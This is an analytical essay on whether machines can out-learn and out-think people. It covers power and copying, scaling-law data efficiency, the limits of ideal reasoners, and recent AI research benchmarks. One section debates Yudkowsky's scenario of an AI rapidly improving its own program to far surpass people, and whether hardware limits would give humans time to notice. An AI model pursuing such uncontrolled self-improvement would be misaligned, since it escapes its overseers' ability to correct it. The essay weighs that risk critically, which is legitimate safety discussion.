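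These figures suggest that machines could act and communicate much faster than people, but they are poor evidence about the quality of thought. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces only 5 bits, however brilliant the move.

### Size and copies

Skull size and food supply limit how large a brain can be, but a company can keep adding chips to a data centre. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. Even if a machine needed 1,000 times a brain's power to do one person's thinking, the data centre could do that of 50,000 people.

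A machine that used far more power than a brain would not necessarily be too expensive to run. A commenter on *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argues that even at 10,000 times a brain's power, the machine would cost less to run than the local minimum wage. That is 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the claim holds only where electricity is cheap or wages are high. At 1,000 times a brain's power, the electricity would cost $2 an hour. On the professional tasks that Zeinali and colleagues measured, the best model used only three to four times as much energy as a brain.

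Copying also makes slow learning practical. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would train such a person, because they would be near retirement by the time they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. But an AI company can spread the cost of the same training over billions of sessions. Patel notes that this works best for common tasks, because a company can't prepare a model in advance for problems nobody has seen.

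More copies don't always get a job done faster, either. If a fraction *s* of a project consists of steps that have to happen one after another, *n* copies can speed it up by at most

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If *s* is one tenth, even a million copies finish less than ten times as fast as one. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may be less useful than a thousand people with different training.

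### How little data could be enough?

Speed and size are advantages that machines already have. Learning language from little data is not, and simply making today's models larger probably wouldn't change that. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*⁰·³⁴ + *B*/*D*⁰·²⁸

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. Loss falls as the model gets better at predicting text. When a training budget is well balanced between model size and data, the middle term is about four-fifths as large as the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so its last term could be 1.8 times as large for the same loss. It could therefore reach that loss with about 8.5 times less data.

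Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people, who are thousands to millions of times more efficient, must be on a different curve. The formula supports that conclusion for this way of training, though other methods have done better in small experiments.

Any learner, however good its method, needs data that contain the information it is supposed to learn. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million. A player who has to find one item among a billion equally likely ones therefore can't be sure of winning, however well they choose their questions.

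A learner needs more data when the data are noisy. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time. Telling which with 95% reliability takes about 27,000 flips if the number is fixed in advance. Prior knowledge can reduce that number. Someone who already knows that the coin came from a factory that makes only fair coins needs no flips. The minimum therefore depends on what the learner assumes at the start.

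In 2019, Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, mostly what words mean. A five-letter word can carry at most 23.5 bits, because there are 26⁵ possible strings of five letters. By this rough calculation, a learner that started with none of this knowledge and learned only from text would need at least half a million words.

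Children hear about 100 million words by early adolescence, 200 times that minimum. The true margin must be smaller, because real sentences are repetitive and mostly tell the listener about people and events rather than about English. If Mollica and Piantadosi are roughly right, no machine could learn English from text with a thousandth of the words a child hears, unless someone built in some of the knowledge. Machines may be able to improve on human data efficiency by more in other skills.

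### A falling apple and an ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky's essay *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people greatly underestimate how much a good enough reasoner could learn from little evidence. It describes a civilisation of very clever people who work out another universe's physics from a few images in their night sky, and then outwit that universe's much slower inhabitants. It also claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

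Three webcam frames of a falling apple couldn't show that general relativity was correct. Near the Earth's surface, its predictions for the apple differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion, which is too small a difference to detect with a webcam that divides the apple's path into perhaps a thousand pixels. The blogger titotal objected in 2023 that such frames fit many other laws equally well. They would also fit a video game in which apples were programmed to fall. Yudkowsky's claim allows for this, since he says only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses under consideration. But a reasoner considering a vast number of hypotheses still needs more evidence to know which to act on.

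The ideal reasoner would also need an impossible amount of computation. It is ideal because it considers every hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. If the right theory takes 400 bits to write down, which is only enough for 50 characters of ordinary computer text, there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, strings of that length to check. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations since it began, so checking each string with a single operation would use all of them.

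Real reasoners have to search selectively, so they sometimes miss the right theory even when the data favour it. *That Alien Message* is right that data alone don't prevent a machine from learning much faster than people do, but it doesn't show that any machine could do enough computation to come close to the ideal. A commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects even human-like learning to take more computation of some kind, but admits that they may be failing to imagine other algorithms.

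### Would efficient brains slow AI down?

Yudkowsky has long warned that an AI about as capable as a person could improve its own program, use its greater ability to improve it further, and far surpass people within days or even hours. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell replies that this could happen only if the AI had a great deal of inefficiency to remove. If the brain's hardware is already close to the practical limit and its way of learning is also good, an AI that matched it would have little inefficiency left. It could still become more intelligent, but mostly by using more computation, and Cannell expects superintelligence to need far more computation than AGI.

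Habryka, a commenter on the essay, answered that a superintelligence could then simply build "a brain the size of a factory". Running human brains takes only a tiny part of the energy people produce, which leaves plenty for an inefficient machine. Another commenter pointed out that Cannell had already agreed that energy wasn't a tight constraint on early AGI. Inefficient machines can be useful. Airliners cross oceans, although a monarch butterfly flies at least 3,000 times as far per joule as the best aircraft in AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*.

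Habryka's reply is a good answer to the idea that the brain's efficiency limits how capable AI can become, but it is less convincing against Cannell's point about how suddenly AI could improve. An AI might rewrite a program in an afternoon, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. If AI could improve only through better hardware, people would probably have time to notice what was happening.

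Cannell's conclusion needs both premises, though, and the one about learning is weaker. Crox estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms has recently tripled each year, and those gains didn't require new chips. They have brought AI closer to people without showing how far it could surpass them, but nobody has shown that the human way of learning is close to the best possible. The hardware premise also covers only conventional computers, not reversible ones.

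### Where machines have already gone further

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and a computer checked every step. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient calculation.

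These proofs are direct evidence that machines, with some human guidance, can surpass what people have managed unaided. They don't show that machines can learn more efficiently than people, because the models had trained on far more text than any mathematician could read. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, since a computer can check whether a proof is right but not whether a plan for running a company is.

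*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently AI models do research on eight problems in AI development, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computation, and the model interpreted the results. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem was used as the standard.

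They scored each model by its compute multiplier:

computation the expert needed to reach a result ÷ computation the model needed to reach it

If an expert took 40 hours to reach a result and a model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person's, including salary.

This is a form of sample efficiency, because experiments collect data and Opus 5.5 needed less experimental computation to find a good answer. But the score doesn't include what the model had read beforehand or the computation it used to think between experiments, so it doesn't show that a machine could become an expert on as little data as a person.

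A machine that chooses better experiments gets more out of the chips it already has, so this ability matters for Cannell's argument. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might speed up its own development. With the trend included, the estimated chance that improving research judgement would be enough to sustain ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as quickly in large research projects as on small problems with clear scores.

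When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance. The experts never tried this harder version, so we can't tell whether they or the model would do better on it. The strongest experts also repeated experiments to check whether small improvements were luck, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

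None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, so the result is weak evidence that people are more inventive. It may only show that 40 hours of computation on a set problem seldom produces, or requires, a new idea.

TasteVal didn't test whether models can choose which problems are worth solving, but Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer in *TASTE*. They showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. But a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks for disagreeing with them. Finding out whether the model or the researchers were right would mean carrying out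 both proposals and comparing the results.
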